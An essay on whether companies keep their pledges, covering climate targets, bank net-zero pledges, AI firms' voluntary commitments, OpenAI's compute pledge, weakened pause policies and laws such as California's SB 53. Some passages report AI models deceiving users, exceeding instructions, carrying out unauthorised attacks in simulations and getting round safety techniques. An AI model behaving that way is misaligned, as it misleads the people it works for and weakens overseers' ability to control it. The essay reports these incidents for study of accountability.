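In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions ended in 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, an organisation that surveys businesses about their effect on the climate. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's emissions, either from its own operations or from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

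They classified the outcomes from the companies' own survey answers:

| Outcome | What the company last reported about the target | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | It had met the target | 633 (60.8%) |
| Failed | It had not met the target, as of the 2021 survey | 88 (8.5%) |
| Disappeared | It had not met the target, as of a survey before 2021 | 320 (30.7%) |

A company in the last group might have announced its target in 2016, reported progress for two years and then left the target out of every later survey. It would still have been answering CDP's other questions, because Jiang and colleagues excluded companies that had stopped reporting altogether. Some probably dropped a target they expected to miss, while others replaced it with a more ambitious one for a later year. As a group, they cut emissions about as much as the companies that met their targets, but they were more likely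 to have fallen behind in earlier years. Only 15% of them dropped the target in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances.

Jiang and colleagues could use emissions data to check the disappeared targets that companies had set as absolute amounts of emissions. About 63% of these would have failed. If the same share held for all 320 companies with disappeared targets, about 202 more companies missed their targets and the true failure rate was 28%, more than three times the reported rate.

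That would be a good record for a set of aspirations, but anyone who took every target as a certainty would have been wrong more than a quarter of the time. The record may also overstate how well companies in general meet their targets, since those with 2020 targets had better environmental performance than others in the CDP data and reported their own results. The pandemic probably helped some of them by cutting production in the final year.

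### Who noticed

Journalists covered three of the 88 failures. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that failed, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words such as "missed". Twelve companies issued press releases about meeting their targets, but no company issued one about missing a target. The researchers found no news coverage of targets that disappeared.

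Investors did not react measurably either. Jiang and colleagues looked at share prices and trading over the three days around the release of the survey results, the companies' own reports and any news stories. They also compared companies that failed with companies that succeeded on the tone of their environmental news coverage, their environmental ratings and the number of shareholder proposals they faced. They found no significant penalty on any of these measures, except that the rating agency MSCI gave lower environmental scores to companies that had missed *unambitious* targets. They could not explain the lack of a penalty by earlier investor reactions to progress reports, or by investors excusing companies for being ambitious. With only 88 failures to study, they could have missed a small penalty, but they would probably have detected a large one.

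The media covered the target announcements of 89 companies but the results of only 51. After the announcements, media sentiment improved and two rating agencies raised the companies' environmental scores, although share prices did not respond. The typical company therefore improved its reputation by making a pledge, with no noticeable loss when it missed the target.

FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan were the only companies whose missed targets reached the media. All three had admitted the failure in their own reports. Headlines named FedEx and Kraft Heinz. Over the 12 trading days around those articles, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's about 4.2% worse. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't show that the headlines caused the lower returns, but they are consistent with the idea that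 missed pledges hurt companies once people hear about them.

Candour also seems to get companies into trouble. Three of the 26 companies that acknowledged a failure received coverage, while none of the 52 that left the failure out of their reports did. A manager who knew these figures would have a reason to say nothing, or to drop the target early. Stricter reporting rules alone may not solve this. More targets disappeared in countries that require companies to disclose environmental information, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target quietly than to fail visibly.

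Companies met more of their targets, and dropped fewer, when the media covered their emissions more heavily. This supports Christensen and colleagues' argument that ambitious talk leads to action when critics keep pressing. But it is only a correlation, and companies that are doing well may attract more coverage.

### Harder targets

Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether the company failed to meet it. If companies missed targets because they aimed too high, harder targets should have failed more often. In a related 2016 study of companies' reported carbon targets, Ioannis Ioannou, Shelley Xin Li and George Serafeim found that companies with more difficult targets completed a larger share of what they had set out to do.

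A company can achieve a larger share of its target than another company and still mislead people more. Suppose one company pledges to cut its emissions by 10% and cuts them by 7%, while another pledges 40% and manages 32%. The second has achieved 80% of its target and the first only 70%. But people who planned around the second company's pledge overestimated its cuts by eight percentage points, compared with three for the first. Defenders of ambitious pledges would prefer the second company, whose cuts might be better for the climate, but the first company's pledge was the more accurate forecast.

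These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which stretch goals led many people to give up. They may differ because researchers assigned the stretch goals, whereas companies choose their own climate targets and know a good deal about what they can achieve. An electricity company that already plans to close its coal plants can announce a steep cut in emissions and be confident of reaching it. Its target then looks both difficult and effective, even if announcing it did not change what the company did.

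### Lending by banks with net-zero pledges

In a 2024 working paper, Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez studied banks that had joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Members pledged to bring the emissions they finance down to net zero by 2050 and to set earlier targets for the most polluting industries. The researchers used official records of bank lending in 19 European countries to compare members with banks that had made no such pledge.

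Banks that joined reduced their lending to the industries they had targeted, but banks that hadn't joined changed their lending in much the same way. The researchers could rule out that the pledges had led members to cut credit to companies in those industries by more than 2.6%. Companies were also no more likely to set their own climate targets after their bank had joined, which counts against the idea that members were persuading customers to change instead of cutting them off. Joining did improve a bank's environmental and social rating.

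Without the comparison with other banks, the pledges would have looked successful. If members and other banks both cut their lending to a polluting industry by 6%, a report about members alone would make the whole cut look like a result of the pledge. The study of the Equator Principles had no such comparison.

The alliance began in 2021 with a main deadline of 2050, but large American banks began leaving in December 2024, and it closed in October 2025. The closure weakens an objection that a defender of aspirational talk could raise, that the lending study came too early.

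### Sixteen AI companies and the White House

AI companies have also made pledges to governments. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple signed up in July 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to protect their models from theft, test them for dangerous abilities and help people recognise AI-generated images and sound.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. They searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled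 the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). The weakest area, with an average of 17%, was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero there, and none earned full marks. Companies averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, usually by offering rewards. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand what the technology can and can't do.

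Some high scores are less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, so they had nothing to label. The other eight averaged 84%. The pledges were also so vague that Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count as keeping them. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

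A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company could have acted without publishing any, since only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and some details of how companies protect model weights would help thieves. The average company earned 16 of 30 points. If it had also done half of the other 14 things without publishing evidence, its real score would be 77%. The scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, and the researchers usually had to rely on a company's own statements to award a point.

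It is also unclear how much the companies had promised. The first seven signed a text that covered only models more powerful than any then available, while later signatories signed one that covered models more powerful than their own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its leading model at the end of 2024. This is a sensible way to compare them, but a company whose models never passed the stated level could say it had promised very little.

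The study can't show how the commitments changed what companies did, and Wang and colleagues don't claim it does. All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. A better test would use the same indicators to score companies that never signed, with documents from before and after July 2023. The comparison would still be rough, because most leading American developers signed.

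Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they have done about it and whether they would have done it without the commitment. Some companies have begun to publish accounts of their progress, such as OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which covers the pledges it made at later summits in Britain and South Korea. But a company that writes its own report can leave out its failures, as most companies that missed their climate targets did.

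### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. The team's goal was to solve the main technical problems within four years, though OpenAI admitted that success was not guaranteed. OpenAI also pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the work over those four years.

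This announcement largely did what advocates of separate statements ask for. OpenAI presented the scientific goal as something it might not reach and the computing power as something it would provide. Providing the computing power was also up to the company in Marušić's sense, since it depended on how OpenAI chose to allocate its own chips rather than on a discovery.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to new products. OpenAI then broke up the team. A few days later *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%.

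OpenAI had not said how it would spread the computing power over the four years, so it could have provided a quarter of the total each year or very little until the last one. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that the pledge hasn't yet come due, but that defence is weak because the team meant to do the work no longer exists.

The phrase "secured so far" also made the pledge smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and later had 500, the pledge would still cover only 20 units, or 4% of the new total. Many people who heard the figure probably thought it meant a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI had.

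In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in August that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This may be more computing power than the original pledge promised, but "safety efforts" could include work that OpenAI needs in order to sell its products, such as filtering harmful requests. OpenAI did not publish figures at the time that would have let anyone check whether it was keeping either commitment.

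People noticed this missed pledge more than most missed climate targets because insiders resigned and talked to the press. The researchers who were counting on the chips also knew how many they had received. Outsiders rarely have such information, and a company can make it even harder to get by discouraging former employees from speaking. OpenAI lost two of its best-known researchers, although they had other disagreements with the company and might have left anyway.

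### Weakened pledges to pause

Companies can also avoid missing a pledge by changing it first. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes regular grades for AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to early June. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels.

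The four changes differed in size. Anthropic had withdrawn most of its pledge to pause, and one reviewer wrote that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its own. The same reviewer faulted OpenAI for leaving room to relax its requirements if competitors did less. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows this if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but the company must first confirm that the risk has really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. METR had recommended a similar escape clause in 2023. OpenAI's clause weakens its pledge, but outsiders would at least learn that the company had used it.

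Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This matters more for the grades, which rest on the reviewers' judgement, than for the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a company's policy. That finding is about the policies' wording, and it doesn't show that any of the four companies reached a danger level and carried on.

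A tally of broken promises would therefore miss these changes, just as a count of failed climate targets leaves out the 320 that disappeared. But Anthropic announced its change and gave reasons, whereas most companies that dropped their climate targets did so silently. The Future of Life Institute also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if other well-resourced companies in several countries stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify, though neither promised to go first.

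### The models OpenAI held back

OpenAI nevertheless held back two models in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first case began on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later it announced a wider pause in some of its model work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety.

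OpenAI had said something similar in its *Preparedness Framework*. If a model in development reaches the Critical level, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A careful reader could have predicted from this rule that OpenAI would restrict work on a model like Astra, but not for how long, because the company decides what counts as sufficient and its leaders may reject the advice of its internal safety group. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and describes stronger protections against harmful use.

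The second case was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

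The decision probably did OpenAI some harm. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. He credits OpenAI for it but thinks governments should be making such decisions, because every AI company has strong financial reasons to release its best model, and OpenAI's competitors may be less careful.

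It is harder to say that OpenAI was keeping a pledge, because its rule about Critical models depends on what a model is able to do, whereas Jain's reasons concerned how this one behaved. Outsiders also had little idea what standard a model had to meet. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI said it would keep using the same underlying model for later versions while it worked on the problems, and it published the safety documentation for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. The shelving therefore delayed OpenAI's next model by weeks but did not end the project.

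OpenAI might have made both decisions without any pledge. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, and a company that releases one may face lawsuits or new regulation. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, fear of losing employees constrained the company at least as much as its published policy, although employees may care more about safety lapses if their employer has publicly promised to avoid them.

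The August case is still the better evidence that a pledge can work, because OpenAI published the rule before needing it. Even if the rule did not change the company's decision, it gave outsiders some basis for predicting that decision, as an honest forecast should. They may not be able to rely on the rule next time, because OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework when it announced the wider pause.

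## When the law treats a missed pledge as a false statement

Investors and journalists rarely punish a company for missing a target, so people who relied on the target may turn to the courts. They usually have to show more than a missed deadline, because judges mostly look at what was true when the company made the pledge. Some legal tests depend on what the speaker intended, and others on the pledge's wording, the warnings that came with it or the evidence behind it.

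### Intentions as facts

In 1885 an English court held a company's directors liable for deceit over a prospectus that asked the public for loans. The directors said they would spend the money on buildings, horses and vans, but they mainly wanted it to pay urgent debts. Lord Justice Bowen remarked that the state of a man's mind "is as much a fact as the state of his digestion." Someone who misstates his intentions therefore misstates a fact, even though the intentions concern the future.

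American courts apply this reasoning to promises under the doctrine of promissory fraud. A promise normally implies that the promiser intends to perform, so a person who promises without that intention can be liable for fraud as well as for breach of contract. The claimant has to prove that the promiser did not intend to perform when making the promise, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the promise and suffered a loss as a result. In *Insincere Promises* (2005), Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass argue that courts are too mechanical in treating a promise as implying an intention to perform. They would treat that implication as a default that the promiser can cancel, for instance by saying that she may choose to pay damages instead of performing.

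A company that pledges to pause AI training after privately deciding not to would fail this test, but it would probably pass if its managers intended to pause and expected to lose their nerve. The law is more lenient than most participants in Marsili's experiments, who said that a mechanic lied when he promised a repair he meant to attempt but thought hopeless.

An engineer who turned down another job because of Anthropic's pledge to pause would struggle to win a fraud claim. An insincere promise would look much like a change of mind unless somebody inside the company had written down a plan to carry on regardless. Anthropic could also argue that nobody could reasonably rely on a policy its board was free to revise.

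### Words too vague to be false

US investors can sue over a false statement only if it would have mattered to a reasonable investor. Judges often dismiss lawsuits over a company's statements about its values because, in their view, the words were "aspirational" and nobody would have taken them as a guarantee. In 2010 Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after the company concluded that he had broken its code of conduct, which it had publicly promoted. Shareholders sued, and in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled for the company. The court called such a code "inherently aspirational" and said that publishing one does not imply that everybody obeys it.

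The investors who sued the coal company Massey Energy did better. An explosion at one of its West Virginia mines killed 29 people in 2010. Massey had told investors that safety came first and had cited accident rates as proof of its good record. In 2012 a judge let the case go ahead, and it later settled for $265 million. It would have been hard to prove "We put safety first" false without the accident rates, which could be checked against records.

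An AI company that says it cares deeply about safety is therefore at less legal risk than one that says it has installed a particular safeguard. This makes sense if listeners discount the vague statement, but it also rewards companies for being vague.

### Warnings and reasons

A US law of 1995 gives companies with listed shares a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, including plans as well as forecasts. In a private lawsuit, a company escapes liability if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. Some appeals courts have taken that "or" literally, so good warnings can protect even a forecast the speaker did not believe.

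Suppose a company announces that it expects to finish a safeguard by June, but its engineers put the chance at 30%. If the company lists the specific technical problems that could delay the work, those courts might protect the company, even though the warnings wouldn't tell investors that it thought a delay was likely.

The safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public and investors have little history by which to judge its forecasts. It also doesn't stop the government from suing. In 2015, in a case about the drug-services company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that an opinion in the documents a company files before selling shares can mislead if the speaker doesn't believe it, or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear.

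Australian law is stricter about evidence. A company that makes a statement about the future without reasonable grounds has misled people, even if it was sincere. It must have those grounds when it makes the statement, according to the law firm HopgoodGanim. Under Australia's consumer law, a company that offers no evidence of its grounds is treated as having had none. Managers who sincerely believed they would meet a June date, despite their engineers' 30% estimate, would not have committed promissory fraud, but they would risk liability in Australia. Managers who had good reasons for saying "80%" would not, even if they then missed the date.

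The Australian rule comes closest to the test for an honest forecast, though it requires more than honesty. A court applying it to Anthropic's promise to pause would ask what grounds the company had, when it republished the promise in May 2025, for expecting that it would pause.

### Three climate pledges

In February 2024 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the American arm of the meat producer JBS over its commitment to be "net zero by 2040." According to Kelley Drye's *JBS Settles NY AG Greenwashing Suit for $1.1 Million*, she mainly argued that JBS had not calculated its total emissions, made a plan or worked out whether the target was feasible, and that it was planning to produce more meat. Insurance Journal's *Meatpacker JBS to Pay $1.1 Million to Settle New York Climate Suit* (2025) reports that a court dismissed the suit in 2025 but gave her 90 days to amend it, and that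 JBS settled that November without admitting wrongdoing.

JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million towards climate-friendly farming and to call net zero a "goal" on its US consumer website, not a "pledge" or "commitment." The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says the attorney general accepted that the payment was not a fine. According to Just Food, JBS must also report on its compliance every year for three years.

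Calling the pledge a "goal" wouldn't fix the problem James alleged. A company that has not counted its emissions and plans to increase production is hardly working towards net zero, so the new word would mislead people too. A more useful term of the settlement requires JBS to name specific steps whenever it tells consumers it is taking action, but JBS can avoid this by stating the goal without mentioning any action. No court decided whether the original pledge was deceptive.

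TotalEnergies, an oil and gas company, advertised its "ambition to achieve carbon neutrality by 2050" and described itself as a major player in the energy transition. Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025) explains that on 23 October 2025 the Paris Judicial Court found both claims misleading under consumer law, even though the company had worded the first as an ambition.

The ruling was narrow, however. The court found only three of the 44 communications that the campaigners had challenged misleading, according to Jones Day's *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025). The same ambition could be lawful or unlawful depending on where it appeared. Osborne Clarke's *Communication on carbon neutrality ambitions Challenges and risk* (2025) reports that the court treated claims on the website where households sign up for energy as commercial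 practices, but treated posts about the group's strategy and new name, on its corporate site and social media, as institutional communication that wasn't selling anything.

TotalEnergies had to pay €8,000 to each of the three groups that sued, plus €15,000 in legal costs. Insurance Journal's *French Court Penalizes TotalEnergies for Deceptive Greenwashing Claims* (2025) reports that the company also had to remove the misleading statements and link to the judgment for 180 days, or pay up to €20,000 a day. The money is trivial for an oil company, but customers could learn about the deception through the link. Companies that miss climate targets rarely make such disclosures.

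In February 2026 Australia's Federal Court dismissed every claim in a case against the gas company Santos. A shareholder group, the Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility, had sued in 2021 over statements in an annual report, an investor briefing and a climate report, including a plan to reach net zero by 2040. AICD's *Santos successfully defends ACCR greenwashing allegations* quotes the judge describing the target as a prediction of what Santos could do "if markets, technologies and regulatory regimes emerge as anticipated." Reasonable readers would understand that a 20-year plan would have to change. Clifford Chance (2026) concludes that ambitious targets are lawful in Australia if companies have a reasonable basis for them and make clear that they depend on future developments.

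The Santos and TotalEnergies results differ partly because of the audience. People who read a gas company's investor briefing probably expect a 20-year plan to have conditions, while a household choosing an electricity supplier may not. Even so, the Santos judgment depends on readers noticing the conditions. Australia's central bank had also attached conditions to its interest rate forecast, but many borrowers remembered only the date. Monash Lens' *Santos greenwashing case* criticises the decision for falling short on corporate accountability but predicts that the standard for such claims will rise.

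A more demanding European Union rule, Directive 2024/825, has applied since 27 September 2026 to claims that sellers make to consumers about future environmental performance. A company making such a claim needs "clear, objective, publicly available and verifiable commitments" and a detailed, realistic plan to carry them out. The plan must set measurable targets with dates and list what is needed to meet them, such as money and staff. An independent expert must check it regularly and let consumers see the findings. A claim without this support is unlawful if it is likely to affect what people buy.

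Under this rule, JBS could not have promised net zero to European shoppers before counting its emissions. But the company does not have to publish its chance of success, and a realistic plan may still be more likely to fail than succeed. The directive also doesn't apply to AI safety, where no law requires a company to have an outside expert check its plan before it advertises a pledge.

### Laws on AI safety frameworks

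California has instead made some AI pledges enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the largest developers of advanced AI must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They choose their own danger thresholds and safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the power to check them.

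The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its own framework. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere company with no basis for its claim could still be liable, much as in Australia. The exemption does not apply to the duty to follow the framework, so a developer that honestly tries to do so and fails may have broken the law.

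While considering the bill, legislators added that exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a California Assembly analysis. Neither penalty would have been enough by itself to make the company in the earlier example pause, because pausing would have cost it $18 million.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, which required them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous."

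In May OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Governance Framework. It pledged there to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports on three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

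This missed pledge is easier to check than most, because a reader can look for the tiers in the published reports. The absence of the tiers doesn't show that OpenAI never assessed the danger. But SB 53 also requires large developers to summarise the assessments they make under their frameworks when they release a model, so an unpublished assessment might not satisfy the law.

In mid-November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the accusations include deceptive safety claims. The case is weeks old, and no court has ruled on it. If it reaches judgment, it may show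 how specific a safety claim has to be before a judge will treat it as false.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows the Californian model. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours and can face fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version legislators first passed in 2025 would also have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That duty would have applied regardless of what a company had pledged, but the governor and legislators agreed to drop it.

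The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. They also agree to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have so far, and may give a range of dates or probabilities. This forecast is separate from the promise, but it covers when danger will arrive, not how likely the company is to keep its word. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

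### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Because the safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, the company's statements about the future had less protection than they would have in an ordinary report to shareholders. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its legal structure as consistent with its "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. Here the word describes an attitude and doesn't promise a particular act, so an American judge might well call it aspirational. The cover is more specific about governance. Directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others the company affects, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will form a majority of the board.

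Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He reads the filing to mean that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, Anthropic will slow its most advanced work only as part of an industry-wide effort. He thinks the filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Five weeks after filing, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, investors who took the prospectus as a forecast would have expected less caution than they got.

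The filing covers what might go wrong in much more detail. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a document of roughly 300. Anthropic warned that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result." Investors can sue over a danger the company left out or a promise it failed to keep, but they can hardly sue over a danger it disclosed that never came about. Lawyers therefore have reason to add warnings and remove promises, and neither change produces a calibrated forecast.

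### Do companies promise less when they can be sued?

Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson reported in 2001 that technology and drug companies published more forecasts of sales and earnings in the year after the 1995 safe harbour became law. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of a lawsuit. In 2009 Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found that companies tended to disclose less after shareholders sued them. Both results suggest that liability leads companies to disclose less, at least about their finances.

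Canadian oil companies reacted more strongly. In June 2024 Canada began requiring companies to back claims about the environmental benefits of their business with adequate evidence gathered by an internationally recognised method. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers that had pledged net zero by 2050, promptly removed almost everything from its website, blaming uncertainty about what the law required. After the JBS settlement, Food Dive noticed that the JBS website had also begun to call the company's net-zero target an "ambition," which is even weaker than "goal."

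The evidence from AI companies is less clear. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew most of its pledge to pause, but Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change seven months before the governor signed the law. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) as a "voluntary framework," and its list of commitments, updated in July 2026, mentions a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI also keeps separate voluntary and legal frameworks. Separating them looks like a way to limit what the law can enforce, though OpenAI's legal framework isn't weaker in every respect, since it covers loss of control and the voluntary one does not.

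Calling a policy voluntary may not exempt it from the law either. Even if a developer has no legal duty to follow the policy, California's ban on misleading statements covers anything the developer says about managing catastrophic risk. A company that published a voluntary pledge to pause with no intention of pausing might break the law as soon as it published the pledge.

How much companies hold back should depend on what the law penalises. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of finishing a safeguard by June, and announcing the date would bring it goodwill worth 3. If the law imposes a penalty of 10 for every missed date, the expected penalty is 4, which outweighs the goodwill, so the company will say nothing. It would announce only dates that it had more than a 70% chance of meeting. If the law penalises only baseless statements, the company can safely announce June with its 60% estimate,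 as long as it can show how it reached that figure, though it would still have to be careful about saying "we will."

The Canadian case is a warning that even a rule about evidence can silence companies if they can't tell how much evidence is enough. Their silence is not always a loss, since nobody should have relied on a net-zero promise from a company that hadn't counted its emissions. But having fewer safety pledges would be a loss if staff use them to win money and attention for work that would otherwise be delayed.

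SB 53 limits what large developers can leave out of their frameworks by listing ten topics each framework must address, but it sets no minimum for how demanding the framework must be. A developer may replace "we will pause" with "we will consider whether to pause," as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. After the change, it can comply by discussing whether to pause, even if it decides not to.

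## How to word, check and revise an AI safety pledge

The law leaves AI companies mostly free to decide how firmly to word their safety pledges, who can check them and when to change them. Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and its Frontier Safety Roadmap are useful for studying those decisions because they word some pledges more firmly than others, and because Anthropic has kept a public record of what became of its goals.

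### Will, expect, aim and recommend

In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic mostly uses four kinds of wording:

| Wording | Example | What it gives the reader |
|---|---|---|
| "We will" | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | A promise with a deadline |
| "We expect to" | Keep meeting the industry-wide standard on basic chemical and biological weapons | A forecast without odds |
| "We aim to" | Have credible outsiders review the Risk Reports | An aspiration |
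| Recommendation | Security against the best-resourced thieves once AI can automate research | A view of what the whole industry should do |

This scheme should suit people who want forecasts, promises and hopes stated separately, but Anthropic doesn't apply it consistently. It puts "will" in front of phrases such as "strive to" and "make a significant effort," which turns a promise into a promise to try. D'Cruz and Kalef would accept a promise to try if something outside the company's control might stop it from succeeding. Anthropic gives such a reason for its caution about outside reviews, saying that no well-established organisations do them.

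Anthropic also words some goals more firmly in one place than in another. It declines to call its Roadmap goals hard commitments, but several of them reappear in a table in the policy, under a "We will" column that a footnote describes as a summary of commitments. One of these is a goal to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats. Someone who read only the table would take these goals for promises. Anthropic could avoid this by giving each item one label and using it everywhere.

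Readers also draw conclusions from what a company leaves out. Anthropic expects to meet its own industry-wide standards for basic weapons and for sabotage by AI systems. It makes no such forecast for novel weapons or automated research, and Mowshowitz infers that it doesn't expect to meet the standards for those. He may well be right, but readers would learn much more from a stated probability, such as 40%, than from silence, and they need that information most for these capabilities.

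A company should also distinguish between describing what it plans to do in some situation and binding itself to do it. A plan is useful even if the company may change it, because officials and other companies can prepare for it. Mowshowitz reads the whole of version 3.0 as a plan and puts the word "commitment" in quotation marks. He says he will drop the quotation marks when Anthropic clearly identifies something that it can't change without a slower and clearer procedure. His test would be a good rule for anyone who thinks a pledge is honest only if something binds the pledger. Under that rule, companies would use "commit" only for pledges that are harder to change than the rest of the document.

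Williams and Freund suggest commitments that would place little burden on Anthropic. It could promise a minimum budget or number of staff for its Roadmap goals, or require its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. Both are up to the company in Marušić's sense, whereas nobody can promise that a research project will succeed. A promised budget should come with published accounts, which OpenAI's pledge of computing power lacked.

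A company that won't promise to pause could still promise to maintain its ability to do so. Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic has dropped the preparations that would make a pause physically possible, and wants a firm commitment to maintain them. Anthropic might, for example, hold a yearly rehearsal of halting a training run. It would give up far less than in a pause, and managers who later decided to stop would know how.

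### Commitments that depend on competitors

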